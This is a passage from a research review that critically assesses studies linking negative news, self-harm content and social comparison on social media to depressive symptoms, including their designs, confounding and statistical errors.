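Relevant news, however, often concerns events that affect the reader directly. According to Vanderbilt University, Tennessee's legislature introduced more than 70 anti-LGBTQ+ bills in 2023 and 2024 and passed more than 20. A young transgender man who reads that one has passed may be distressed because he has lost a right, and a feed with less negative content would only delay his finding out.

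### Compulsive reading of bad news

*Doomscrolling, mental health, and psychological well-being in adolescents and adults* (Li and Yin, 2026) defines doomscrolling as persistent or repetitive engagement with mostly negative online information, commonly with difficulty stopping. By this definition, the Vermont study by Price and colleagues measured ordinary news exposure rather than doomscrolling, despite using the word in its title, because participants could tick "social media" after seeing just one coronavirus post.

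Li and Yin reviewed 44 studies and pooled the correlations from those that reported suitable ones. Doomscrolling correlated with depressive symptoms at 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.52, six samples) and with anxiety at 0.35 (0.27 to 0.43, twelve samples). These correlations are far stronger than anything in the diary studies, but nearly all the reviewed studies surveyed people only once, so the correlations mostly compare different people rather than the same person from day to day. Li and Yin rate the certainty of the evidence as very low and estimate that a new study of depression could find a correlation anywhere from −0.14 to 0.71.

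The measures may inflate the correlations. Depressed people tend to dwell on negative thoughts and struggle to pull away from them, so they may score higher on a scale about being unable to stop reading bad news even if they see no more of it than others. Sharpe and colleagues, who reviewed 17 studies, report that researchers have no agreed standard and have used measures ranging from single questions to adapted scales for smartphone problems.

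### News use in panels and device logs

Multi-year panel studies have so far provided little evidence about negative news. For *Digital media engagement and its relationship with depression severity*, Syed, Preiss and colleagues (2026) surveyed Czech adults five times between 2020 and 2025, with about 1,100 participants each time. Interest in economic and serious news hardly correlated with depressive symptoms in any wave (0.01 to 0.06), while engagement with interactive content and readers' comments correlated more strongly (0.15 to 0.31). But the researchers only correlated answers within each wave and did not test whether news use came before a change in symptoms, although five waves of data would allow this.

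In *Relationship Between Internet Use Purposes and Depressive Symptoms Among Chinese Older Adults*, Wu and Yang did look across waves and found that watching news online preceded fewer depressive symptoms. Their method applies the logic of the cross-lagged panel model to individual activities and symptoms, so lasting differences between people can bias its results in the same way. Older people who follow the news online may be healthier or better educated, for example. The study also covered news of every kind, so it doesn't show that distressing news is harmless.

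Device logs do not rely on participants' recall. *Depressive symptoms are reflected differently across digital contexts* (2026) used logs from phones and computers to compare people with different levels of depressive symptoms. Their news use differed by 0.15 standard deviations on phones and 0.06 on computers, neither distinguishable from zero. Average phone session length differed more clearly, by 0.37 standard deviations, as did night-time use, by 0.33. The study measured how much people used news sites and apps but not how negative the news was, a gap it shares with research on screen time.

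### A news feed on Bluesky

The largest study with logged behavior is *The Hidden Toll of Social Media News* (Pal, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). It compared about 165,000 users of Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter that opened to the public in February 2024. Roughly half had interacted with News, one of many feeds users can choose, which lists headlines from verified news organisations, newest first. The others had never interacted with it.

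Pal and colleagues counted users as exposed from their first recorded interaction with the feed, which could be bookmarking it or liking, reposting, quoting, commenting on or writing a post in it. Users who read the feed daily without interacting could therefore end up in the comparison group, and a single bookmark was enough to count as exposure even if the user never returned. The researchers did not rate how positive or negative the headlines were.

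The matching worked as follows:

1. Give each comparison user an artificial start date, drawn from the dates on which the News users had begun.
2. Describe each user's behavior over at least 30 days before that date with 520 measures, including posts per day, common phrases, and signs of depression and anxiety in their language.
3. Use these measures to estimate how likely each user was to interact with the News feed. This estimate is called a propensity score.
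4. Sort users into ten bands by propensity score and drop any band with too few users from either group, which left seven.
5. Compare the two groups' later posts within each band, then average the results.

After matching, the groups differed by at most 0.21 standard deviations on any of the 520 measures, down from 1.34. Software then scored users' later posts for language typical of several mental health problems.

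| Language in posts | News users | Matched users | Ratio | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.74 | 0.49 | 1.51 | 0.86 |
| Anxiety | 0.55 | 0.41 | 1.36 | 0.47 |
| Stress | 0.66 | 0.51 | 1.28 | 0.46 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.47 | 0.40 | 1.16 | 0.22 |
| Loneliness | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.59 | −0.70 |

The depression ratio means that News users' posts scored 51% higher than matched users' posts, not that News users' own scores rose by 51%. Over the two months after first contact, the gaps in depression and anxiety immediately widened sharply, then shrank somewhat and levelled off. Expressed loneliness dropped immediately and kept falling.

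Pal and colleagues suggest that news strains people emotionally while giving them something to discuss with others. News users wrote about two comments a day, compared with 0.28 for matched users, and this contact might well relieve loneliness. But commenting on the News feed was one of the ways to be classed as a news user, so part of the difference follows from the definition.

The scores may also reflect a change in what people wrote about, which could raise the depression score and lower the loneliness score without any change in how they felt. The software learned to recognise depression and loneliness from word patterns in Reddit forums on those topics. Someone who starts posting about wars and layoffs will use more bleak words, whatever their own mood, and will write less about themselves, including about having no friends. News users wrote "I" and similar words 6% less often than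 matched users, and "they" and similar words 91% more often.

The size of the difference, 0.86 standard deviations in depressive symptoms, adds to the doubt because it would be enormous for a first interaction with a list of headlines and is far larger than any effect in the diary studies. Measuring symptoms through posts also misses people who post less when they are depressed, and the analysis excluded users who stopped posting altogether. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are not clinical and that the design does not establish causality.

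Matching people on 520 measures cannot balance differences that those measures do not cover. Suppose a woman first opens the News feed in the week her employer announces redundancies. Her earlier posts looked just like those of her matched counterpart, whose artificial start date fell in an ordinary week. Her posts turn gloomy at once and partly recover over the next two months. The study found this same pattern, but in her case the redundancies could have caused all of it.

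The study's warning about bookmarks is weaker still. Each additional bookmark was associated with an increase in depressive language about 15 times as large as the increase for each additional comment. But a person bookmarks a feed once and may comment hundreds of times, so one bookmark is hardly comparable to one comment. Users with more bookmarks also used fewer angry and negative words and more positive ones, which is odd if the depression score tracks low mood. Surveying a few thousand of these users with a standard questionnaire would show how closely the scores match their symptoms.

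## Self-harm material, social comparison and other content young people meet

A headline about a bombing is easy to score on a scale from negative to positive because almost everyone finds it grim, but many posts are harder to score because readers react to them differently. A girl who ate lunch alone may feel hurt by a photograph of classmates laughing on a beach, which software would label positive, and comforted by a stranger's account of a breakdown, which it would label negative.

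### Posts without a clear valence

For *Adolescents' Experiences of Social Media Content Types and Wellbeing* (2026), Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues interviewed 27 British adolescents aged 14 to 19 about screenshots of posts that TikTok or Instagram had recommended to them. One 17-year-old compared herself with pretty women in her feed even when she knew they wore makeup or had edited the picture. A 19-year-old said holiday posts gave her an idea of what she ought to look like on holiday, although she hadn't been paying attention to anyone's appearance. But an 18-year-old said seeing other people's mental health problems made her feel less alone with her own.

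The effect of a post could also depend on when someone saw it. One participant found self-harm content validating at 13 but later came to think it had been harmful, and was upset when it kept appearing years afterward. Another enjoyed a gentle trend about healed scars until people began to post recent injuries to the same song. The interviews can't show how common such reactions are, because the researchers recruited partly through mental health networks and many participants were recalling events from years earlier.

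A diary study gives some idea of how these posts relate to mood. In *Characterizing Adolescent Social Media Experiences and Links to Momentary Affect*, Sequeira, McKone and colleagues (2025) surveyed 94 Americans aged 12 to 15 three to five times a day for 15 days. Participants ticked what had happened on social media since the last survey. Some items were threatening, such as bullying or an argument, and others were rewarding, such as an encouraging comment. The researchers treated three items separately because they could be either: getting pulled into drama, seeing posts about drugs or alcohol, and seeing people post about their mental health. The table gives within-person correlations with mood reported in the same survey, with 95% confidence intervals.

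| Experience since the last survey | Negative feelings | Happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening | 0.27 (0.20 to 0.35) | −0.07 (−0.15 to 0.01) |
| Rewarding | −0.01 (−0.08 to 0.06) | 0.13 (0.07 to 0.20) |
| Ambiguous | 0.07 (−0.02 to 0.16) | −0.07 (−0.15 to 0.02) |

The ambiguous experiences had no clear association with mood. Posts about depression may have comforted some adolescents and upset others, so that the effects cancelled out, or most participants may have scrolled past without caring much.

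Threatening experiences were associated with worse mood at the time but not at the next survey a few hours later, once the model accounted for earlier mood (−0.04 points, 95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.05). Either the upset faded quickly or a bad mood had made participants more likely to report a threat. Data on these experiences were limited, since 41% of participants reported none in the whole period. The study also measured mood rather than depressive symptoms.

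*Momentary Associations Between Emotional Responses to Social Media and Affect* (2024) found that participants were in a less positive mood at moments when they responded more negatively than usual to social media. Some association was almost guaranteed, because someone already in a bad mood will probably respond badly to whatever is on the screen. Sequeira and colleagues mostly asked what happened rather than how it felt, which avoids this problem.

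### Self-harm material

Researchers worry that posts about self-harm could prompt imitation as well as worsen mood. Valence scores do little to separate posts that encourage self-harm from posts about recovering from it, because both might score as very negative. *The Journey of Engaging With Web-Based Self-Harm and Suicide Content* (2024) lists peer support, help in a crisis and documenting recovery among people's reasons for engaging with such material.

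Few people say that seeing self-harm content improves their mood. In *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?* (2025), 63% of the 1,831 respondents who had seen such content said it worsened their mood and 3% said it improved it. *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* (2026), a survey of more than 5,000 people, found that 35% felt worse and under 2% felt better. Another 53% said the effect depended on their emotions at the time. The Australian results don't include that answer, which may explain much of the difference between the two surveys. A post can also comfort someone without improving their mood, for instance by making them feel less alone.

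Survey estimates of how often people imitate self-harm content vary widely. Among Australians who had ever harmed themselves, about one in six said they had done so as a result of content they had seen. In the larger survey, about three quarters of those with a history of self-harm said they had copied what they saw, but nearly all of its respondents had such a history, so its sample was very different. Both figures depend on respondents' own judgment of why they hurt themselves, which may be mistaken.

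A panel study can at least establish whether people saw self-harm posts before they harmed themselves. In one published in 2019, Florian Arendt, Sebastian Scherr and Dan Romer surveyed 729 Americans aged 18 to 29 in May 2018 and again a month later, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Self-harm Images on Instagram Associated with Subsequent Self-harm in Viewers*. At the first survey, 43% had seen at least one self-harm post on Instagram. These people were more likely than the others to report harming themselves at the second survey, and they had more suicidal thoughts and a higher risk of suicide. The analysis controlled for earlier self-harm.

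Controlling for earlier self-harm helps, but a single earlier report is only a rough measure of lasting vulnerability, which could lead someone both to see more of this material and to self-harm again. The sample was also unusual because the researchers recruited through internet gaming sites, more than 80% of participants were women, and the invitation said that suicide was one of the survey's topics, which may have attracted people already concerned with it.

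About 80% of those who had seen self-harm posts said they came across them by accident. This makes it less likely that distressed people had simply gone looking for the material, the most obvious form of reverse causation. But distress could still make accidental exposure more likely. A ranking system might show such posts to people who linger over sad videos, and people in distress may have distressed friends who post about it. Comparing later self-harm between accidental and intentional viewers would help distinguish these explanations. Judging by the percentages, however, only about 60 participants had seen the posts other than by accident, too few for a precise comparison.

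A later panel study followed more people for longer, but it measured exposure to websites rather than feeds. *Trajectories of Persistent Exposure to Self-Harm–Encouraging Websites and Subsequent Mental Health Outcomes* (Mitchell, Gewirtz-Meydan and Banyard, 2026) analyzed two surveys of 2,197 Americans aged 13 to 22, taken a year apart. In each survey, participants said whether they had seen a website that encouraged suicide, self-injury or extreme dieting. Participants had to decide for themselves whether social media counted.

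For each outcome, the researchers excluded anyone who already reported it at the first survey. They then estimated how likely the others were to report it a year later, adjusting for factors including symptoms of depression and anxiety.

| Outcome at the second survey | No exposure | Exposure at first survey only | Exposure at second survey only | Exposure at both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 21.3% | 25.6% | 28.5% | 33.4% |
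| Self-injury | 10.2% | 15.9% | 20.6% | 25.7% |
| Disordered eating | 5.3% | 8.8% | 7.4% | 11.7% |

People who reported exposure at both surveys had significantly higher rates of all three outcomes than people who reported none. Those who reported it only at the second survey had a significantly higher rate of self-injury.

These groups partly obscure the order of events. At the second survey, participants reported websites seen during the past year and self-injury during the past two weeks. A girl who began to hurt herself in the spring, and was still doing so when she looked up such sites in the summer, could therefore count as newly exposed. People exposed only at the first survey had seen the sites beforehand. Their rates were also higher than those of unexposed people, but none of the three differences was statistically significant. Comparing everyone exposed at the first survey with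 everyone who wasn't, whatever they saw later, would have been more informative.

In supplementary analyses, Mitchell and colleagues looked at each type of site separately. The clearest evidence concerns eating, as participants who had seen sites encouraging extreme dieting had higher odds of later disordered eating, even if they reported such sites only at the first survey. Sites encouraging suicide were not significantly associated with later suicidal thoughts but were associated with self-injury. This pattern is hard to explain as simple imitation. A general vulnerability that leads people both to the sites and to self-injury would fit better, though the researchers describe these analyses as exploratory.

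The study also recorded why people had visited the sites. The odds of reporting exposure again a year later were about a quarter as high for people who had seen a site by accident (odds ratio 0.28, 95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.41) and nearly three times as high for those with a deliberate reason, such as wanting privacy or having nobody to ask offline (2.75, 1.83 to 4.14). Repeated exposure was also more common among people with more symptoms of depression and anxiety at the first survey. Accidental viewers, who were the majority in the Instagram study, may therefore differ considerably from people who return to such content.

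Researchers also have follow-up data on disturbing content other than self-harm material. *Prospective associations between internet use and poor mental health* (2020) found that female participants in a British cohort were at greater risk of later depression if they had come across pornography or violent or gruesome material online. The association remained after adjustment for earlier mental health problems. Participants reported their own exposure. The questions covered the whole internet, so the study doesn't show how much social media feeds contributed.

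### Depressive symptoms and later experiences

Janssen, Valkenburg and colleagues (2025) started with symptoms in *A harsher reality for adolescents with depression on social media*, whereas most of these studies started with exposure and looked for later harm. They gave 479 Dutch adolescents aged 14 to 18 a ten-item questionnaire about depressive symptoms and, a few days later, had them start a 100-day diary. Each evening, participants reported whether they had posted, chatted with friends or scrolled, and rated how it had felt on scales from 0 to 100. They completed an average of 92 daily entries each.

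The researchers averaged each person's ratings over the whole period and correlated them with the initial symptom score.

| Average over the diary period | Correlation with initial symptoms |
|---|---|
| Insecurity about oneself while scrolling | 0.45 |
| Feeling ignored by friends online | 0.41 |
| Preoccupation with reactions to one's posts | 0.22 |
| Feeling supported by friends online | −0.21 |
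| Satisfaction with responses to one's posts | −0.17 |
| Finding photos and videos funny | −0.13 |
| Time spent scrolling | 0.09 |

Adolescents with more symptoms scrolled for about as long as the others but found it much more unpleasant. The 81 participants above the questionnaire's clinical cut-off averaged 34.7 for insecurity while scrolling, compared with 17.0 for the rest. Unpleasant experiences were more strongly related to symptoms than pleasant ones were.

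Because the questionnaire came first, nothing that participants saw during the diary could have caused their initial scores. The correlations therefore fit the idea that depressive symptoms make social media more unpleasant, and they are stronger evidence for it than a survey that measured both at once would be. But experiences often persist for months. A boy whose friends ignored him all autumn might have been depressed by January, when the study began, and still have been getting no replies in March. His symptoms would predict his later experiences even though his friends' behavior had caused the symptoms. The analysis used one symptom score and one set of averages per person, so it can't show whether symptoms or experiences changed first.

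Janssen and colleagues' study also can't separate what adolescents saw from how they reacted to it. One question asked how insecure participants had felt about themselves that day while looking at photos and videos on social media, and two girls with identical feeds could answer it very differently. The researchers argue that daily reports reduce the influence of depression on memory, which is probably true, but depression could still affect a girl's diary answers. They acknowledge that participants with more symptoms may have had more negative content in their feeds, and suggest using data donation to find out.

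They also conclude that depressed adolescents differed more from other adolescents in these experiences than from each other. Their method doesn't support that. It compares mean squares, which divide the variation between the two groups by 1 and the variation within them by 477, the number of independent comparisons in each case. By the figures in the paper, only about 11% of the total variation in insecurity while scrolling was between the groups and the other 89% was within them, so many depressed adolescents felt little insecurity while scrolling and many other adolescents felt a lot.

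Sequeira and colleagues describe an earlier panel by Jacqueline Nesi and colleagues that measured depressive symptoms and responses to social media a year apart, in adolescents of about 14. Those with more symptoms had more negative responses a year later, as Janssen and colleagues' account would suggest. More surprisingly, those with more *positive* responses had more symptoms a year later. One possible reason is that adolescents whose mood improves most with likes and compliments suffer most when the likes stop, though the result may not hold in other samples.

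### Upward comparison

Psychologists' standard explanation for how a cheerful post can hurt is upward social comparison, in which a person judges themselves against someone who seems better off, such as a classmate who looks prettier or more popular. This can happen even if the post isn't boastful and was meant kindly.

Irmer and Schmiedek (2026), in *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use*, tested whether children who feel worse after comparing themselves with people who seem better off later have more depressive symptoms. They recruited 200 German children aged 10 to 14, who completed a depression questionnaire, kept a diary for 14 days and then answered the questionnaire again. Each evening, the children rated how much they had used Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and how sad, unhappy, miserable and afraid they had felt. They also rated how far they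 agreed with six statements, including that others "have a better life than me".

On days when children used social media more than usual, they made slightly more upward comparisons (within-person correlation 0.12), and on days with more comparisons they felt worse (0.31). Social media use by itself was hardly related to negative feelings (0.05). The model then linked these daily patterns to depressive symptoms in three steps, which the researchers estimated together:

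1. Estimate a slope for each child, meaning how much the child's negative feelings rose on days with more upward comparisons than usual.
2. Estimate whether children with steeper slopes had more negative feelings on average over the fortnight.
3. Estimate whether children with more negative feelings on average then scored higher on the second questionnaire than their first score would predict.

Multiplying the coefficients from the second and third steps gives the indirect effect of a steeper slope on symptoms. This effect was 0.18, and its 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) was 0.08 to 0.34. When the researchers replaced comparisons with social media use, the indirect effect was 0.03 (−0.29 to 0.42).

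The phrase "rather than" in the paper's title is stronger than these intervals justify. The interval for social media use is nearly three times as wide as the one for comparisons and easily includes 0.18. The two slopes are in different units, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the study clearly could not rule out a sizable effect of children's reactions to social media.

The positive result may also stem from how low the ratings were. The children's negative feelings averaged only 1.3 to 1.7 on a five-point scale. A child who answers 1 nearly every night has almost no room for a slope, whereas a child with a steep slope must have had some bad days, which raise the average. This alone could produce the association in the second step. The third step's result is also unsurprising, since two weeks of sadness and misery ratings should predict a depressive symptom score at the end of them.

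Upward comparison may be partly a symptom of depression. Differences between children accounted for 59% to 70% of the variation in answers to the six statements, so the answers reflected a lasting outlook more than the events of the day. A depressed child might say something like "Others are happier than I am" whether or not they had used a phone. The statements also didn't mention social media, so a child could have been thinking of something offline, such as a classmate's new bike.

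An earlier paper, *Associations between youth's daily social media use and well-being* (2023), linked comparison to social media more directly. Children who used social media more had lower well-being, but this association disappeared once the model included upward comparisons. The researchers interpreted this as evidence that social media lowers well-being through comparison. However, the same result would appear if children who already thought little of themselves both made more of these comparisons and used social media more.

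Social comparison doesn't hurt everyone who browses. For *Social Media Browsing and Adolescent Well-Being* (2022), researchers surveyed 353 adolescents up to 126 times each over three weeks. Browsing was associated with lower well-being, either at the time or afterward, in 25% of those who felt envy when they browsed and 13% of those who didn't.

This is a problem for studies that score only valence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four out of five positive posts raise a viewer's mood by one point, while the fifth, about a party she wasn't invited to, lowers it by one. The average positive post would raise her mood by 0.6 points, so a researcher would report a modest benefit of positive content and miss the harmful posts, even if the software classified every post correctly.

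### TikTok records and later symptoms

Cork, Piwek and colleagues, in *The Association Between TikTok and Mental Health*, analyzed TikTok data donated by 161 users and found that the type of content was more strongly associated with well-being than general measures of use were. Users with higher levels of depression watched more videos of animals and wildlife, though the association was very small. It seems more likely that people who feel low look for something soothing than that these videos cause depression, but the study was cross-sectional and so can't show which came first.

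*Digital traces of child maltreatment* followed 129 adolescents aged 13 to 18, nearly a third of whom had experienced maltreatment. The participants donated parts of their TikTok archives, including videos viewed, posts and likes. The researchers first used machine learning to find behaviors that distinguished the maltreated adolescents from the rest. Searches per week distinguished the two groups best, followed by session length and posts per week. They then tested whether these behaviors predicted later depressive symptoms. Having more followers and posting less predicted an increase in depression six months later.

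Together, these two signs describe someone who has a large following but has gone quiet. Going quiet could be an early sign of depression rather than a cause of it, and a large following might bring unwelcome scrutiny. Maltreatment could also explain the result, because it raises the risk of depression and the researchers chose the behaviors for their connection with maltreatment. With only 129 participants and several behaviors to test, the result could also be due to chance.

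The study combined logged behavior with a later measure of symptoms, which few other studies have done. But its findings concern what adolescents did on TikTok, and it did not report whether the videos they watched were positive or negative.

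## How mood and life events shape what people choose to see

A link between negative feeds and depressive symptoms has three likely explanations. Negative content may lower people's mood, low mood may lead people to negative content (reverse causation), or an event such as a breakup may cause both the low mood and the negative feed (a time-varying confounder). All three can be true at once. Kelly and colleagues analyzed a year of phone screenshots and found that people had slightly more depressive symptoms when their screens showed more negative content than usual, which is consistent with any of these explanations.

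### A breakup and a gloomy feed

A life event can produce a within-person association between negative content and depressive symptoms even if the content has no effect on anyone's symptoms. In a hypothetical ten-week study, a woman's boyfriend leaves her at the end of week eight. The share of negative posts in her feed varies from week to week, but her symptom score on the CES-D depends only on the breakup.

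| Weeks | Number of weeks | Negative share of feed | CES-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the breakup | 4 | 10% | 10 |
| Before the breakup | 4 | 30% | 10 |
| After the breakup | 1 | 40% | 20 |
| After the breakup | 1 | 60% | 20 |

Her averages are 26% and 12 points. The within-person coefficient comes from her weekly deviations from those averages:

w = sum of (exposure deviation × symptom deviation) ÷ sum of (exposure deviation²) = 480 ÷ 2,440 ≈ 0.20

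Without knowing about the breakup, a researcher would find that her symptoms were 2 points higher for every 10 percentage points of extra negative content. A researcher who knew about it could compare the weeks before the breakup only with each other, and do the same for the weeks after. Both comparisons would correctly show no effect.

The breakup might also hurt her partly through her feed, for instance if she keeps seeing photographs of her former boyfriend on holiday. Adjusting for the breakup would not hide that effect, because the researcher would still be comparing weeks with different feeds. Finding out about such events is harder. The researcher can ask about breakups in a questionnaire, but will probably miss the month of quarrels beforehand, and can't list everything else that might upset someone.

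### What each design can rule out

The table shows which alternatives to an effect of content each kind of study can exclude.

| Design | Lasting differences between people | Low mood leading to negative content | Events that affect both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off survey | No | No | No |
| Same person compared across weeks | Mostly | No | No |
| Same person, with content measured before symptoms and earlier symptoms held constant | Mostly | Partly | Only events the researchers measured |
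| Content assigned at random | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Controlling for earlier symptoms only partly rules out reverse causation, because mood can change between questionnaires. A man might feel fine when he fills one in on Sunday, become low on Tuesday, look for sad videos on Wednesday and report more symptoms the following Sunday. His higher score would follow the videos even though his mood had dropped before he watched them.

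Randomly assigning content shows whether it affects mood, but not whether mood affects people's choice of content. To learn that, researchers would have to change people's mood and observe what they choose. In *Does Social Media Use Increase Depressive Symptoms?*, Hartanto, Quek and colleagues (2021) note that most if not all experiments had changed people's social media use instead, probably because that is easier. They argue that low mood may lead people to go online for comfort or reassurance, and that researchers have neglected this reverse causation. As evidence, they cite panel studies in which depressive symptoms preceded heavier use, including those by Heffer and colleagues and by Puukko and colleagues.

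That evidence concerns how much people use social media, not how negative their feeds are. Hartanto and colleagues also acknowledge that knowing whether social media use or depression came first doesn't rule out a common cause. They go too far in saying that experiments don't support an effect of social media on depression, because one experiment they cite found that limiting use to 30 minutes a day reduced depressive symptoms over three weeks.

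### Adjusting for clicks and searches

A researcher with a log of people's clicks and searches might try to remove the influence of those choices by comparing people who clicked and searched equally often. This can hide part of the effect of content, because a post may affect mood partly through what people do after seeing it. Suppose a video about a shooting lowers each viewer's mood by 1 point, and half of viewers then read the comments, which lowers their mood by another 2 points. The total effect averages 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 points, but holding comment reading constant would give an estimate of only 1 point.

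The adjustment can also create an association where none exists. Suppose half of 400 people see a video about heartbreak in the morning. Half of the viewers and half of the non-viewers are already in a low mood, and the video changes nobody's mood. Everyone who saw the video or is in a low mood then searches for breakup songs.

Of the 300 people who search, 200 saw the video, and half of those 200 are in a low mood. The other 100 didn't see it and are all in a low mood, because they had no other reason to search. A researcher who looked only at searchers would conclude that the video protects people from low mood, an error statisticians call collider bias.

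Searches made before someone sees negative posts can help researchers account for life events. If a man looks up "how to get over her" on Monday and his feed is gloomy on Tuesday, the search is a sign of the breakup, and adjusting for it removes some of the confounding. But people use their feeds every day, so a click on Tuesday may be both a reaction to Monday's posts and a sign of the mood that influences Wednesday's choices. Methods such as marginal structural models can handle this, but only if researchers have measured everything important that affects both exposure and mood.

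### Browsing, symptoms and mood

Kelly and Sharot ran four studies to test whether mood affects what people browse online and whether browsing affects mood. In studies 1 and 2, they used a word list to score the webpages that 287 and 447 people had browsed. Participants also answered nine questionnaires on problems such as depression, anxiety, obsessive thoughts and alcohol use. The researchers combined these answers into three scores for anxious depression, social withdrawal, and compulsive behavior with intrusive thoughts.

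People who browsed more negative pages had more symptoms, with correlations of 0.127 in study 1 and 0.138 in study 2. Negative browsing therefore accounted for less than 2% of the variation in symptoms between people. The association did not differ detectably between the three scores, so it was not specific to depression. Browsing positive pages was unrelated to symptoms in study 1 but was associated with fewer symptoms in study 2.

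These correlations come from comparing different people, whose symptoms the researchers measured only once. They remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, ethnicity, income, education and language. But they can't show whether the browsing or the symptoms came first, or whether something else, such as a divorce, caused both.

The mood ratings are more informative about timing because some participants rated how happy they felt immediately before and after each browsing session. The table shows standardized coefficients for the participants with usable ratings, 164 in study 1 and 400 in study 2.

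| Association | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Happier mood before browsing, then negativity of pages | −0.082 (p = .048) | −0.097 (p = .049) |
| Negativity of pages, then happier mood afterward | −0.044 (p = .022) | −0.093 (p = .008) |

Happier people went on to browse slightly less negative pages, and people who browsed less negative pages felt slightly better afterward, even after controlling for their earlier mood. The evidence that mood affects browsing is weak, since both p-values are only just below the usual significance threshold. Study 2 had one session per person, so it compared different people. Study 1 had up to five sessions per person, but the model as described doesn't separate each person's usual mood from session-to-session changes in it.

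An outside event could also explain the results. A woman who has found a lump in her breast might look up the symptoms of cancer and feel worse half an hour later. Her mood rating before the session would reflect only part of her worry, so adjusting for that rating would not fully remove the effect of finding the lump.

### Assigned pages and free browsing

Study 3 tested for cause and effect. One group read two pages chosen at random from six very negative ones, and the other read two from six neutral ones. Both groups rated their mood before and after reading, then browsed freely for ten minutes. Kelly and Sharot report that the negative pages lowered mood and that the people who read them then browsed pages with more negative wording. On average, 3.4% of the words on those pages were strongly negative, compared with 2.6% in the neutral group (d = 0.44, p = .026), a difference of about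 three words on a 400-word page.

The printed mood results contradict this account. In the PubMed Central copy of the article, both the text and a figure caption give average mood after reading as 6.5 in the negative group and −4.8 in the neutral group. The mood scale ran from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy), so by these figures the negative group was happier than the neutral group after reading. But the regression coefficient for the negative pages is −0.503, which agrees with the researchers' description.

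The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the labels on the two means. The mean labeled negative has a standard error of 3.06, compared with 2.79 for the one labeled neutral, although the negative group was larger (55 people against 47) and should normally have the smaller error. If the labels are switched back, both errors imply nearly the same spread of mood ratings, about 21 points, as they should in a model of this kind. The negative pages would then have lowered mood by about 11 points on the 100-point scale.

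Other figures don't match either. The article reports a t-value of −5.0, but dividing the coefficient by its printed standard error gives −7.6, and the two means and their errors imply an absolute value of about 2.7. Any of these would be statistically significant, so the pages probably did lower mood, but the size of the drop is uncertain. The data are public, so others can check the figures.

Study 3 also did not properly randomize people between its two groups. Kelly and Sharot instead recruited each group through identical advertisements within 35 minutes of each other. The groups were probably similar, since nobody knew there were two versions. A bigger concern is that the researchers excluded 37 of the 139 people who finished, because their free browsing after reading the assigned pages had not produced enough text. If reading about something horrible made some people give up or switch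 to videos, the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable.

Even with perfect randomization, the study could not show that low mood caused the negative browsing, because the researchers changed what people read rather than changing their mood directly. Someone who has just read about a murder may look up the trial out of curiosity, whatever their mood. A better test would be to lower people's mood without introducing a topic, perhaps with sad instrumental music, and then track what they browse.

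### Labels on search results

In study 4, Kelly and Sharot tested whether people would avoid negative pages if they knew what to expect. In the first part, 109 people chose one of three search results on each of three topics. About half saw labels indicating whether each page tended to make people feel better or worse. They chose fewer negative pages than people who saw no labels (p = .043). They also chose more positive pages, but this difference was not quite significant (p = .052). The researchers again recruited the groups separately instead of assigning people to them at random.

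In the second part, 200 new participants all saw labels. They chose positive pages 48% of the time and negative pages 24% of the time, and they were happier after choosing more positive pages. Kelly and Sharot conclude that the labels improved mood, but without an unlabeled group they could not test this. People who were already cheering up may have chosen more positive pages, and the analysis can't rule this out because it adjusted only for mood at the start of the study, not before each choice. A "feel better" label could also make people expect to feel better, whatever the page contains.

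Kelly and Sharot have built a browser plug-in that estimates a page's emotional effect and how much it will help someone act or learn. They don't recommend labeling pages by emotional effect alone, because a smoker searching for information about cancer, for example, may need to read something unpleasant.

### How strong the loop could be

Kelly and Sharot describe a self-reinforcing loop, in which low mood leads people to negative content, which lowers their mood further. Their own coefficients suggest that one browsing session adds very little. In study 2, a drop of one standard deviation in mood went with browsing that was 0.097 standard deviations more negative, and browsing that was one standard deviation more negative went with mood that was 0.093 lower afterward. Even if both associations are entirely causal, the additional drop in mood is

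0.097 × 0.093 ≈ 0.009 standard deviations

or less than 1% of the original drop. The figure for study 1 is about 0.4%. Errors in the mood ratings and text scores probably make these estimates too low, and a person may browse many times a day. But for the loop to keep someone depressed, its effects would have to build up faster than mood recovers, and none of the four studies tested that.

The studies also provide no direct evidence of a loop involving symptoms, and Study 3 changed mood only for minutes. Kelly and Sharot chose mood because it is much easier to change than symptoms, and they suggest that changes in mood could eventually affect symptoms. Sharot was less cautious in an interview with MIT News, saying of people with mental health problems, "After browsing this content, their symptoms become worse." The studies can't support that claim because they did not measure symptoms before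 and after browsing.

The browsing was also mostly outside social media, and the main results remained after Kelly and Sharot removed participants who had visited password-protected social media pages. The study therefore doesn't show whether the same thing happens in feeds, where a ranking system determines much of what people see.

### Sad pictures and sad music

Experiments on pictures and music provide clearer evidence that depressed people choose differently. *Sad as a Matter of Choice?* (Millgram, Joormann and colleagues, 2015) compared students who met the criteria for depression in a clinical interview with students who did not. In one experiment, 61 women saw ten sad, ten happy and ten neutral pictures, and after each one chose whether to see it again or look at a black screen. On average, the depressed women chose to see 5.4 of the sad pictures again, and the others chose 3.6 (p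 = .037). Both groups chose to see nearly all the happy pictures again, so the depressed women did not prefer the sad pictures to the happy ones.

Music produced a stronger result. When 65 women had to pick one of six clips to hear in full, the odds of choosing a sad clip over a happy one were 6.5 times as high in the depressed group. In another experiment, Millgram and colleagues taught students to strengthen or weaken their emotional reactions by changing how they thought about a picture. Depressed students chose to strengthen their reactions to sad pictures 58% of the time, compared with 33% for the other students.

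These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for how sad and happy participants felt at the time, although the preference for sad over neutral music was no longer statistically significant. Millgram and colleagues conclude that depressed people are more motivated to feel sad, possibly because sadness is familiar to them. According to PsyPost (2024), later work by Millgram's team found that depressed students were also more likely than others to distract themselves from pleasant emotions in daily life.

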